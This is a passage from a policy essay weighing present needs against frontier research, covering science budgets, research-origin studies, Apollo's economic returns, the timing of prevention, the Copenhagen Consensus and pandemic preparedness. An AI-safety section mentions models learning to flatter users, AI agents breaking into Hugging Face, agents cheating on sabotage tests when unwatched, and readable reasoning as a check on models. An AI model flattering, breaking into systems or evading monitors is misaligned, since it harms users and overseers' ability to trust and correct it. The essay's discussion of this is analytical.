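In July of that year, Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved. The law did not redirect the money to American science or the American poor. For fiscal 2026, President Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half and NASA's science programmes by 47%. His budget would have cut total non-defence spending by more than a fifth and raised defence spending by 13%.

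Congress rejected most of Trump's proposed science cuts. Trump signed the bill covering NASA and the National Science Foundation in January 2026, and Congress funded most of the remaining agencies on 3 February, after a brief partial shutdown. The science figures below come from Zhang's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (2026), STM's *NIH and most science agencies funded for FY2026*, and a message APS sent to its supporters.

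| Programme | Fiscal 2025 | Enacted change for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $48.3 billion | Up about 1% |
| National Science Foundation | $9.1 billion | Down less than 4% |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.2 billion | Up slightly |
| NASA science | $7.3 billion | Down about 1% |
| Defence Department basic research | $2.5 billion | Down about 5% |
| Diplomacy and foreign aid | About $59 billion | Down about 16% |

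Science did not gain the money that aid lost. The largest gain in the table, at the National Institutes of Health, was about $0.5 billion, while diplomacy and aid together lost about $9 billion. Aid has its own subcommittee, so the savings could reach science only if appropriators raised other subcommittees' shares. They may have done some of this to avoid deeper cuts to science, as the White House used cuts to space in 1967 to spare other programmes. The totals do not rule this out.

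The idea that a cut to science would have paid for aid is much weaker. The president who wanted to halve the National Science Foundation also wanted to spend less on the hungry abroad. If Congress had accepted his whole budget that year, both would have lost money, so anyone who cared about either had good reason to oppose it.

Even money that Congress approves may never reach its intended programme. Zhang reports that the White House cancelled the National Science Foundation's fiscal 2025 funding for major construction, saying that Congress had improperly labelled the money as emergency spending.

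## Does frontier work help with present needs?

Ernst Stuhlinger told Sister Mary Jucunda that money cut from NASA would not reach hungry children, and that the space programme would help to feed them. If he was right about the second claim, the fifth premise of the present-first objection is false, and people who withhold money from frontier work may hurt those they want to help.

How much frontier work has to help the urgent need depends on pass-through, the share of a withheld dollar that reaches that need. Let *h* be the good that a dollar of frontier work does indirectly for the urgent need, which is one part of the *f* in the earlier test. Even a critic who places no value on the frontier work itself should want to withhold the dollar only if *t* × *p*, the urgent need's gain, is larger than *h*. Suppose a dollar spent directly on the need does one unit of good. If the whole dollar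 reaches the need, the cut is harmful only if frontier work indirectly does more than one unit of good for it, which is a high bar. If only a tenth reaches it, any indirect benefit above 0.1 units makes the cut harmful.

### The count and the lens-grinder

Stuhlinger supported his claim with a story he called "supposedly true." About 400 years ago, a count in a small German town gave much of his income to the poor, who often suffered from plague. He met a man who spent his evenings grinding lenses and using them to look at tiny creatures, and took him into his household to do this full time. The townspeople were angry that the count was paying for "a useless hobby" while they suffered. This work, and similar work elsewhere, led to the microscope. Stuhlinger concluded that the count had relieved far more suffering by funding the work than he could have by giving the town everything he could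 spare.

The history of medicine supports only part of this. Instrument makers were building microscopes by the early 1600s. The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher examined the blood of plague victims in Rome in 1656 and reported tiny worms, but his instrument was too weak to show the bacteria and he probably saw blood cells. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, saw bacteria in the 1670s. In 1876, two centuries later, Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax. Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in Hong Kong in 1894, but doctors had no reliable cure until the 1940s.

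By then plague had long been gone from most of Europe. Western Europe's last great outbreak began in Marseille in 1720. Historians still argue about why the disease retreated. Quarantine, which didn't require a microscope, is one of the main explanations.

Stuhlinger was right about the long run. Koch could not have done his work on tuberculosis and cholera without a microscope, and such discoveries have saved far more people than any count could have fed. But the townspeople were complaining about their own plague. The lens-grinder did nothing for them or their great-grandchildren, so *h* was about zero for any need the count could have called present.

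Stories like this one leave out the failures. At about that time, Emperor Rudolf II paid both astronomers and alchemists at his court in Prague, and the alchemists never made any gold. A patron in 1600 could not easily have told whose work would turn out to be useful, so a fair estimate of what the count could expect for his money has to include the alchemists.

Stuhlinger also never asks what the money would have achieved if the count had spent it on the plague. Towns then paid watchmen to keep out travellers from infected places, and bought food for quarantined families so they could stay in their houses. Some of this probably saved lives within the year. It is unclear how much the count's money changed, since other people were doing similar work. They would have developed the microscope at about the same time without him, just as CERN found the Higgs boson after Congress cancelled the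 Super Collider.

### Tracing inventions back to their origins

In the 1960s researchers began trying to replace such stories with counts. They picked useful inventions, traced each one back to the discoveries it relied on, and asked what share of those discoveries came from people with no practical aim. Their answers ranged from less than 1% to about 70%.

The US Defense Department produced the lowest figure. It had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what it had gained. Teams of engineers and scientists compared 20 weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft, with the older equipment they replaced. The teams found 710 "events," each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight*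 (1969), each team had about three months per system, and none believed it had found every event.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson published the main results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research outside any programme with a practical mission. Nearly 95% of the events began with a recognised defence need.

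The teams got this poor result for curiosity-driven research after excluding most of the places where they might have found its contribution. They ignored everything before 1945 and everything a new weapon shared with its predecessor, which was usually 10 to 20 years older, so radio and Newton's mechanics did not count. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science might well prove its value over 50 years or more. The 1969 report adds that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. It also concedes that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. The teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo.

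The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). It set no time limit and went back as far as the 1850s. Of some 340 events, it classified about 70% as "non-mission" research, done without special regard for any application, about 20% as mission-oriented research, and 10% as development.

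Seventy per cent of the non-mission work was finished 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented work. The table uses these figures to estimate what the Chicago team would have found with a shorter window. It starts with 100 events and assumes that all the development work took place in the final ten years.

| Years counted before the innovation | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events | Development events | Non-mission share |
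|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| 30 | 49 | 16 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 37% |

A 20-year window, like the Defense Department's, removes more than two thirds of the non-mission research from the count and lowers its share from 70% to about 48%, which is still far above 0.3%. The choice of inventions probably explains much of the remaining gap. The Defense Department studied better versions of existing weapons, while the Chicago team studied new civilian products, and a first video recorder probably depends more on recent physics than a second model of torpedo does. The Chicago team also had looser rules for classifying events, and each study's result suited its sponsor. Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), conclude that the two studies don't really contradict each other.

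Medicine had a similar dispute. In 1966 President Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets." The American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps feared that officials would apply the lessons of weapons research to disease. They asked about 40 physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. For the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge that doctors had needed first. They looked at about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential. In 1976 they reported in *Science* that 41% of the 529 were not clinically oriented and that 62% described basic research.

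Comroe and Dripps called a study basic if the researcher tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, so their 62% could include a cardiologist investigating why a patient's heart fails. People who quote the figure often take it to mean research without a practical aim. The 41% is closer to what the Defense Department meant by undirected research, because it covers articles whose authors never suggested that the work had any bearing on human disease.

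Richard Smith, later editor of the *BMJ*, complained in 1987 that the study was itself unscientific, since Comroe and Dripps did not explain how they had chosen their experts or counted the votes. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies but had to give up because they could not find a workable definition of an essential body of knowledge. A strict definition gave the same path for every advance, from discovery through animal tests to the clinic, while a loose one let in almost anything. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women in premature labour helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became common only after somebody combined the results of earlier trials. Under a loose definition, the statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential knowledge too.

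Grant and colleagues then tried another method. They polled more than 1,700 staff who cared for newborns and chose five advances, among them mechanical ventilation and ultrasound. They collected recent papers on each advance, took the 5% of earlier papers that those cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. This took them back about 17 years. They classified only 2% to 21% of the research as basic, depending on the advance, and warned readers not to make too much of these figures. A presentation in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science Policy and Management* (2005) adds that papers on the two advances with the lowest figures, ultrasound and intravenous feeding, were unlikely to cite basic research in any case.

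| Study | What the researchers traced | How far back | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 weapon systems, 710 events | To 1945, and only what was new | Research outside any mission programme | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 5 innovations, about 340 events | To the 1850s | Research without regard to application | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 heart and lung treatments, 529 articles | No fixed limit | Articles with no clinical aim | 41% |
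| Comroe and Dripps | The same articles | No fixed limit | Articles that sought a mechanism | 62% |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | Basic research | 2–21% |

Despite their disagreements, these studies together suggest that research with no practical aim seldom helps with a practical problem within 20 years, but often proves to have been necessary over 50 years. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on the benefits of animal research, cites two recent examples. The main work behind the cancer drug ipilimumab took 433 publications over 46 years, and the work behind ivacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 355 over 47 years.

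Whether benefits that take so long to arrive can answer the objection depends on how long the need lasts. Someone who is hungry this winter gains nothing from a discovery that becomes useful in 2070. But hunger and malaria were present needs in 1970 and still are, so research that Stuhlinger's contemporaries paid for has had time to help. A critic who expects a problem to last another half-century has to count slow benefits in favor of frontier research.

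### Following research forward

All of these studies started with inventions that worked, so, like the lens-grinder story, they leave out research that failed to produce one. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that included the failures by starting with the research and following it forward. It tracked 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major new treatment or means of prevention. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in a randomised trial and found positive results for 19. Five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use.

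That is a poor record for research chosen because the researchers promised a practical result, though one very good treatment could make up for a hundred failures. More recently, *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) started from 2.4 million studies published between 2011 and 2020. The 37,050 are about 1.5% of that total, but many of the others had had only a few years to prove useful.

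RAND Europe and Brunel University examined 29 grants for heart and stroke research 15 to 20 years after funders had awarded them. By then, clinical research had done more for society than basic research, which had done more for other academics, according to Science Business' *New report helps inform decisions about how science should be funded* (2011). This fits the evidence from weapons and is what a critic who wants results soon would predict.

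Patents allow much larger counts, because inventors have to cite the earlier work their inventions build on. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles. It found that 61% of the patents led back to at least one article, directly or through other patents and papers, and that about 80% of the articles cited at least once led forward to a patent. *Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation* (Fleming and colleagues, 2019) estimated that almost a third of American patents rely on federally funded research.

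*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) found that, over 27 years, about 10% of grants from the National Institutes of Health led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic grants were as likely as applied ones to produce such an article. This result is more favorable to basic research than the weapons study's, partly because anyone can cite a published article, whatever its author's purpose. But a citation is weak evidence that an inventor needed the research, since it may have been added to satisfy a lawyer, and many patents never become products.

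Counts of links don't show a funder what an additional dollar would do. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) comes closer. Because of how the National Institutes of Health ranks applications and divides its budget, some fields receive slightly more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. By comparing these fields, the paper estimates that an extra $10 million in funding leads to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Public medical research therefore causes inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The estimate doesn't establish whether 2.7 patents help sick people more than $10 million of treatment would, since a patent may protect a major drug or almost nothing.

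Larger budgets also may not bring proportionally larger benefits. Akst reported in *The Scientist* on a study that found little benefit to American public health from 50 years of rapid growth in biomedical publications. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who co-wrote the study, blamed "increasing friction in the system." Life expectancy depends on many things besides research, so this is weak evidence about the value of any one grant.

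### What the Moon programme gave back

Stuhlinger made far stronger claims for space than these studies make for medicine. He told Sister Mary Jucunda that the space programme produced about a thousand technical innovations a year, and that the spin-offs alone from a voyage to Mars would be worth "many times the cost." By the mid-1970s NASA was publicly crediting space technology with improvements to heart pacemakers, grooves that stop cars skidding on wet roads, and devices that kept the ground frozen under the Alaskan oil pipeline.

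NASA also paid economists to estimate the total economic return. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute calculated that the $25 billion (in 1958 dollars) spent on civilian space research between 1959 and 1969 would return $181 billion by 1987, or about seven dollars for every dollar spent. The institute estimated how much of the growth in American productivity came from research of all kinds, then assumed that NASA's research was as productive as the average, which is most of what a sceptic would want the study to prove.

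Chase Econometrics estimated an even higher return in 1976, 43% a year, by relating NASA's past spending to the country's productivity. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed this work in 1977 in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* and found that the estimate depended heavily on debatable choices in the statistical model. When Chase tried again in 1980 with better data, it found no statistically significant effect on productivity.

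In 1976 a third firm, Mathematica, estimated only what the country gained because NASA had brought four technologies into use sooner. The four included integrated circuits and a computer program for testing the strength of structures. The gain came to about $7 billion, most of it from integrated circuits. This approach at least allows for the possibility that somebody else would have developed the technologies later, but how much later is hard to judge. Apollo's guidance computer used a large share of the first integrated circuits, but so did the Air Force's Minuteman II missile, and the Air Force would have bought them even without Apollo.

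*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) is the most careful attempt so far to separate the effect of NASA's money from the fact that NASA gave contracts to places that were already doing well. It uses declassified American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to measure how closely the patents filed in each American county before the space race resembled Soviet technologies. Counties with a close match could expect more NASA work once the race began, because of Soviet rockets rather than their own economic prospects. The paper then follows local manufacturing, industry by industry, from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. In space-related industries, NASA's research spending raised output, employment and investment. People moved to these places for the jobs, but too few to suggest that the gains came merely at the expense of other places.

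The boost was real, but Kantor and Whalley also found that it was about as large as the one other studies attribute to ordinary government spending. Spending on housing, roads or a war on poverty would probably have stimulated the economy about as much. If so, the growth that Apollo caused is a poor reason to prefer it to any of those, although it is still a fair reply to someone who thinks that money spent on space does nothing for the economy on Earth.

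Even a large return for the country might have done little for the poor. The poorest fifth of American families received about 5% of all family income around 1970. If they also got 5% of the gains from space research, a return of $7 per dollar spent would have brought them 35 cents, spread over many years. The earlier estimate for the 1967 budget cuts was that 11 cents of each dollar taken from space protected the poverty and school programmes. On those figures, the poor did better with the space programme than with the cut, as they would have with any return above $2.20 per dollar. If the whole dollar had reached them, the space programme would have needed to return $20 per dollar to match that. But this calculation favours NASA by assuming that the other 89 cents would have produced no growth. If other spending stimulates the economy as much as space did, as Kantor and Whalley's result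 suggests, the advantage largely disappears.

Stuhlinger's best prediction was that satellites would monitor crops, soil and drought, which they now do. NASA launched its first weather satellite in 1960 and the first Landsat, which photographs the land, in 1972. Since the 1980s, an American famine-warning service has used satellite images of vegetation to spot failing harvests in Africa. But these satellites cost a tiny fraction of what Apollo did, and none of them needed an astronaut on the Moon. Amitai Etzioni, one of Apollo's critics, had asked for more useful satellites in 1964. The benefits of the whole space programme are therefore weak evidence for the value of Apollo, its most expensive part.

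Stuhlinger expected Sister Mary Jucunda to ask why engineers should build life support for astronauts before building a sensor for heart patients. He answered that a difficult goal inspires work that a direct approach would not. The evidence from weapons suggests otherwise, since nearly all the useful events began with somebody trying to meet the specific need. Apollo may well have inspired people to become engineers, but nobody has shown that this helped heart patients more than paying engineers to work directly on heart problems would have.

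### Safety research in everyday products

Research on long-term AI risk has already produced one very large spin-off. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were partly motivated by safety, since people find it hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and a capable machine that pursues a badly written goal could be dangerous. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to score well with that program. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

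Five years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When asked for respectful answers, the new models produced about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3, but they were no less biased on standard tests. So work that began partly with concern about future systems helped with one present harm but not another. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, in November 2022.

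Some people who worry about catastrophe regard this as a failure. A raw language model is awkward to use, and training on human feedback turned it into something companies could sell. ChatGPT's success then drew money into the field and pushed rival laboratories to release their own products sooner. If safety research sped up the race, it may have worsened both the long-term risk and the present harms. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that others would soon have found similar ways to make the models useful. The count's lens-grinder and NASA's integrated circuits raise the same question of what would have happened anyway, and nobody can answer it precisely. The method also created a new problem, because a model trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users.

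The example shows that *h* can be negative. It also suggests that AI differs from the space programme, where the benefits to ordinary life came mostly from side projects. The AI models that might one day be dangerous are already in use, so a method for controlling them can reach the public within a few years. Better containment, for instance, would have protected Hugging Face from the AI agents that broke into it in the summer of 2026, and researchers also want it for much more capable systems.

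### Present harms that add up

Work on present problems can also help with future ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" one builds up gradually. In her scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software, economic disruption and violations of rights each weaken society a little and make the others worse, until society collapses under a shock it would have survived if it were healthier. If a catastrophe would happen this way, people who work on disinformation or privacy are already working to prevent it.

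*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) applies similar reasoning to jobs. It argues that the safety field has concentrated on misuse and rogue AI while neglecting what automation does to workers. It cites a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators did. The paper links automation to catastrophe by arguing that people influence society partly by being needed. If companies and governments no longer depend on human labour, voters and consumers may find it harder to control them.

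This argument is plausible, and it gives critics who care about wages a reason to care about the long term, and people who care about the long term a reason to care about wages. But it has much the same weakness as the claims for space. The figures describe online freelance work, and nobody has measured how much a lost job raises the chance that humans lose control, or how much a retraining scheme lowers it. Anyone who finds the spin-offs of safety research too speculative should apply the same standard to the claim that present-day reforms might prevent catastrophes. Kasirzadeh's argument also gives no reason to think these reforms would make the decisive kind of catastrophe less likely, since a country with excellent privacy law and full employment could still build a system it cannot control.

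### Where the two need different work

Overlap varies so much between projects that an average for "AI safety" or "AI ethics" would not help a funder much.

| Work | Help with present harms | Help with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models before release | Finds bias and dangerous advice | Finds dangerous abilities |
| Securing AI agents | Prevents fraud and break-ins | Makes it harder for a system to escape control |
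| Retraining and income support | Helps people who lose their jobs | Some, if the gradual kind of risk is real |
| Rules against arrest on a facial-recognition match alone | Prevents wrongful arrests | Very little |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Very little | Makes it harder to build a biological weapon |
| Detecting models that hide their aims | Some, and more as agents spread | Could reveal a system preparing to resist control |

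Cutting the projects in the first two rows would be a poor way to move money to present harms, because part of their funding already addresses those harms. DNA screening is a better test of the objection. Almost all of its value lies in preventing a disaster, so a critic who would rather spend the money on legal aid is describing a real trade-off, if the money would actually go to legal aid. The rule about arrests, by contrast, serves a present need. People who study deceptive models shouldn't be expected to produce it as a by-product, so a society that wants it has to pay for it separately.

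Even shared work can involve different skills. An auditor testing hiring software for bias might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A researcher testing an agent for sabotage gives it a task and a chance to cheat when it appears that no one is watching. Both need access to the model and the legal right to publish what they find. A law that grants outside testers access would therefore help both, although time spent on one test is still unavailable for the other.

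Sometimes the two aims conflict. Hazra and colleagues object to the secrecy of the leading companies and want open training data, so that writers and artists can see who used their work and claim royalties. Many people who fear misuse would rather keep the most capable models closed, since a company cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. A company could meet both demands by opening its data and keeping its model closed. The demands conflict when a critic of concentrated power wants the models themselves to be open, because releasing a model to weaken a monopoly also makes it available to anyone who wants to build a weapon with it.

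## When waiting is cheap and when it is not

A critic can accept that frontier work is valuable and still ask why society should pay for it this year. The fourth premise of the present-first objection is that the work can be done later with little loss. This is usually true of exploration but riskier to assume of prevention, because the danger may arrive before the defence is ready.

### Exploration and prevention

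Kennedy had set the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. If Johnson had taken Charles Schultze's advice and postponed the landing, it might have come in 1971. The rocks would have been just as informative two years later. The United States would probably still have been first, since the Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. The country would have lost some prestige and some money, because it would have had to pay the project's staff for longer.

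Some exploration does have a deadline. In the late 1970s the outer planets lined up so that one spacecraft could fly past Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, an alignment that happens about once every 175 years. NASA launched Voyager 2 in 1977 to take advantage of it. But astronomers had worked out the date more than a decade earlier, so NASA knew how long it could wait. A city deciding whether to build a flood barrier has no such date. It might be able to wait fifty years without harm, or a flood might come before the barrier is finished.

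This limits how far the comparison with Apollo supports either side. The budget fights of 1967 are evidence about where money goes when a government takes it from frontier work, which is as relevant to AI research as to rockets. But they aren't evidence about how much harm a delay would do, so a critic who is right that the Moon landing could wait still needs separate evidence that AI safety work can.

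### Building a defence against an unknown date

Suppose a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate of 0.02 a year, which is about a 2% chance each year, and that protection takes ten years to build and works perfectly once finished. At a constant rate *r*, the chance that the catastrophe comes within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*rT*),

where e is about 2.718. If the builders start now, they finish after ten years, and the chance that they are too late is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If they start in ten years they finish after twenty, and the chance rises to 33%.

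Now suppose that by waiting three years they would learn enough to halve the building time. They would finish after eight years, and the chance of being too late would fall to 15%, so the short wait would be better than starting immediately.

If the rate of danger is constant, the danger depends only on when the work is finished, so waiting reduces it if the wait shortens the building time by more than its own length. The size of the rate determines how much difference waiting makes.

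| Yearly rate | Too late if building starts now | Too late if it starts in ten years | Too late after a three-year wait and five years' building | Share of the protection's value lost by a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2% | 4% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 33% | 15% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 86% | 55% | 63% |

The last column, which assumes that nobody learns anything during the delay, gives the figure to use in the pass-through test when a funder postpones frontier work instead of cancelling it. In the earlier illustration, a dollar does three times as much good for the urgent need as for frontier work. At a rate of 0.02, a ten-year postponement then does more good than harm if more than 6 cents of each dollar reach the urgent need. At a rate of 0.1, the threshold is 21 cents. Both thresholds assume, as before, that someone finds a new dollar for the frontier work later.

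The three-year wait looks good only because the builders learn so much during it. If they learn mainly by building, or if the funder stops paying for both study and construction, they will start in three years knowing no more than they do now and finish after thirteen, with a 23% chance of being too late. A wait is worthwhile only if someone pays for research in the meantime, and that research is also frontier work.

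### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a hugely important technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, this view implies that even if superintelligence becomes dangerous one day, whatever people do now to prepare for it will turn out to have been "mistargeted." The reviewer adds that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this objection only to safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

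This has some merit. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin about one way the expected path to superintelligence has changed. Earlier writers imagined a single program that rewrote its own code until it became superintelligent. Today thousands of researchers and AI systems improve the next model together, and people can watch and correct them along the way. Anyone who built a defence against the self-rewriting program twenty years ago would have wasted part of the effort.

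The American swine flu programme of 1976 is an example of acting too soon. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme that December because it seemed to cause a rare paralysis in about one person in 100,000. Some advisers had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and use it only if the virus spread. That plan would have completed the work with a long lead time while delaying the step that did harm, which is often better than either acting at once or waiting.

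Ord divided work on existential risk in a similar way in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that research on the details of a particular danger is better done late, when people can see the danger more clearly. Setting the direction of a field is better done early, while that is still easy, and so is recruiting people who will train others. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people working in the final year can't replace ten people working for ten years. He recommended spending more of the next decade on groundwork and leaving more of the direct research until afterward. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule the direct research is now due.

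One of Ord's examples of how long groundwork takes, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), is the field of AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what he meant by "AI governance." Hundreds of people now work in it. A government that wanted those specialists in 2026 could not have got them by starting in 2025.

Early choices can also become hard to undo. Today's most capable models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, so people can read much of their reasoning and check it for signs of trouble. Ord thinks companies should agree never to give up readable reasoning for efficiency. They seem reluctant to give it up now, and he expects this restraint to get stronger the longer it lasts. If one company abandoned readable reasoning and its rivals followed, researchers might never get it back.

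Ord thinks uncertainty about the date is no reason to wait. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because experts find that credible too. He also doesn't expect the uncertainty about AI to clear up before the events arrive, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

He is equally critical of people who drop every slow project because AI might arrive first. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at roughly one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. The other half of the time, a quicker project is better, partly because few people work on AI safety now and each can make more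 difference than they could in a crowded field later.

### Climate change at the Copenhagen Consensus

Critics who want preventive work to wait have a famous precedent. In May 2004 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who thought the world was spending its money on the wrong environmental problems, brought eight leading economists to Copenhagen to set priorities. Three had won Nobel prizes, and another was Thomas Schelling, who had written about the little girl and the Massachusetts hospitals. According to the Copenhagen Consensus statement, they were asked how best to advance global welfare, especially in developing countries, if governments had an extra $50 billion.

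Specialists wrote papers on ten problems and made more than 30 proposals, and two critics replied to each paper. The panel's eight economists discussed the proposals for a week, mainly by comparing costs with benefits, and then each ranked them independently. The panel's list used the median of their rankings. The economists left out about half of the proposals, including all those on education and civil war, because they had too little information to judge them.

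The panel ranked HIV prevention first, expecting $27 billion to avert nearly 30 million infections by 2010, or about $900 per infection. Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people came second at $12 billion, free trade third, and malaria control fourth at $13 billion. Two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, took the last three of seventeen places. The panel thought these three would probably cost more than they were worth.

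This is a better version of the present-first objection than most critics offer, because the panel named a sum of money, compared specific uses for it, and recommended some over others. The panel also assumed that any money withheld from one use would go to another, since the $50 billion was hypothetical and the economists could allocate it however they chose.

The low ranking of climate measures depended heavily on discounting, which means counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, used a low rate of about 1.5% a year because most of the benefits would come after a century or more. His critics preferred higher rates, closer to what investors earn. Preventing $100 of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $23 today at 1.5% but 76 cents at 5%, so the choice of rate can decide whether a policy is worth its cost.

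The effect is much smaller over a short period. Preventing $100 of damage in ten years is worth $86 today at the lower rate and $61 at the higher one. If an AI catastrophe might come within a decade, discounting is a weak reason to postpone work on preventing it, though it was a powerful reason to postpone work on climate change.

In *Seeking a global solution* (2004), Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who had led a World Health Organization commission on health in poor countries, objected to the question itself. He pointed out that its budget, $50 billion over five years, was 0.03% of rich countries' income. A sum that small favoured cheap, narrow schemes. The HIV, nutrition and malaria proposals alone came to $52 billion, which left nothing for anything lower on the list. Sachs added that rich countries had already promised to raise their aid by about $140 billion a year, 14 times the budget's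 $10 billion a year, which would have paid for both the health schemes and long-term work on climate.

Sachs also thought the panel had misread the climate evidence. Cline estimated that his main proposal would return two dollars for every dollar spent, and both of his critics wanted some early limits on emissions, with stricter ones later. The economists on the panel were interested in a carbon tax that started low and rose, but they did not rank it because they had not examined one in detail. Sachs wrote that if the panel had had more time, the headline might have been that it supported a carbon tax. He noted that the panel included no natural scientists or public health specialists and had five days to consider 32 proposals.

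The Economist, whose correspondent sat in on the private discussions, denied that anyone had steered the panel. Cline wanted stronger measures than Kyoto, and none of the eight economists dissented from the verdict on climate. A youth forum that heard the same presentations ranked climate change ninth out of ten, so the panel's age doesn't explain the result.

The panel supported frontier research. It ranked work on new farming technology for poor countries fifth and urged governments to spend more on finding cheaper ways to cut emissions. It wanted to start this research immediately but delay expensive cuts, much like the advisers who wanted to store the flu vaccine. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, partly because Germany and other countries had bought huge numbers of them while they were still expensive, and manufacturers learned by making them. So although the drop in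 price seems to vindicate waiting, it would have been much slower if every government had waited. Meanwhile, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a third in twenty years, and much of that gas will stay in the air for centuries.

### Preparing for a pandemic before 2020

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics. SARS had spread in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. In 2016 an international commission organized by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost an average of more than $60 billion a year, and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparing for them. By those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented a thirteenth of the loss.

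Most of that money never came. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research group, estimates that donors gave poorer countries $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of all health aid. In the United States, the main federal grant that helps states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, without adjusting for inflation, and grants to prepare hospitals fell by roughly half. During the swine flu pandemic, officials handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles, from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 they had about 12 million usable ones and thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

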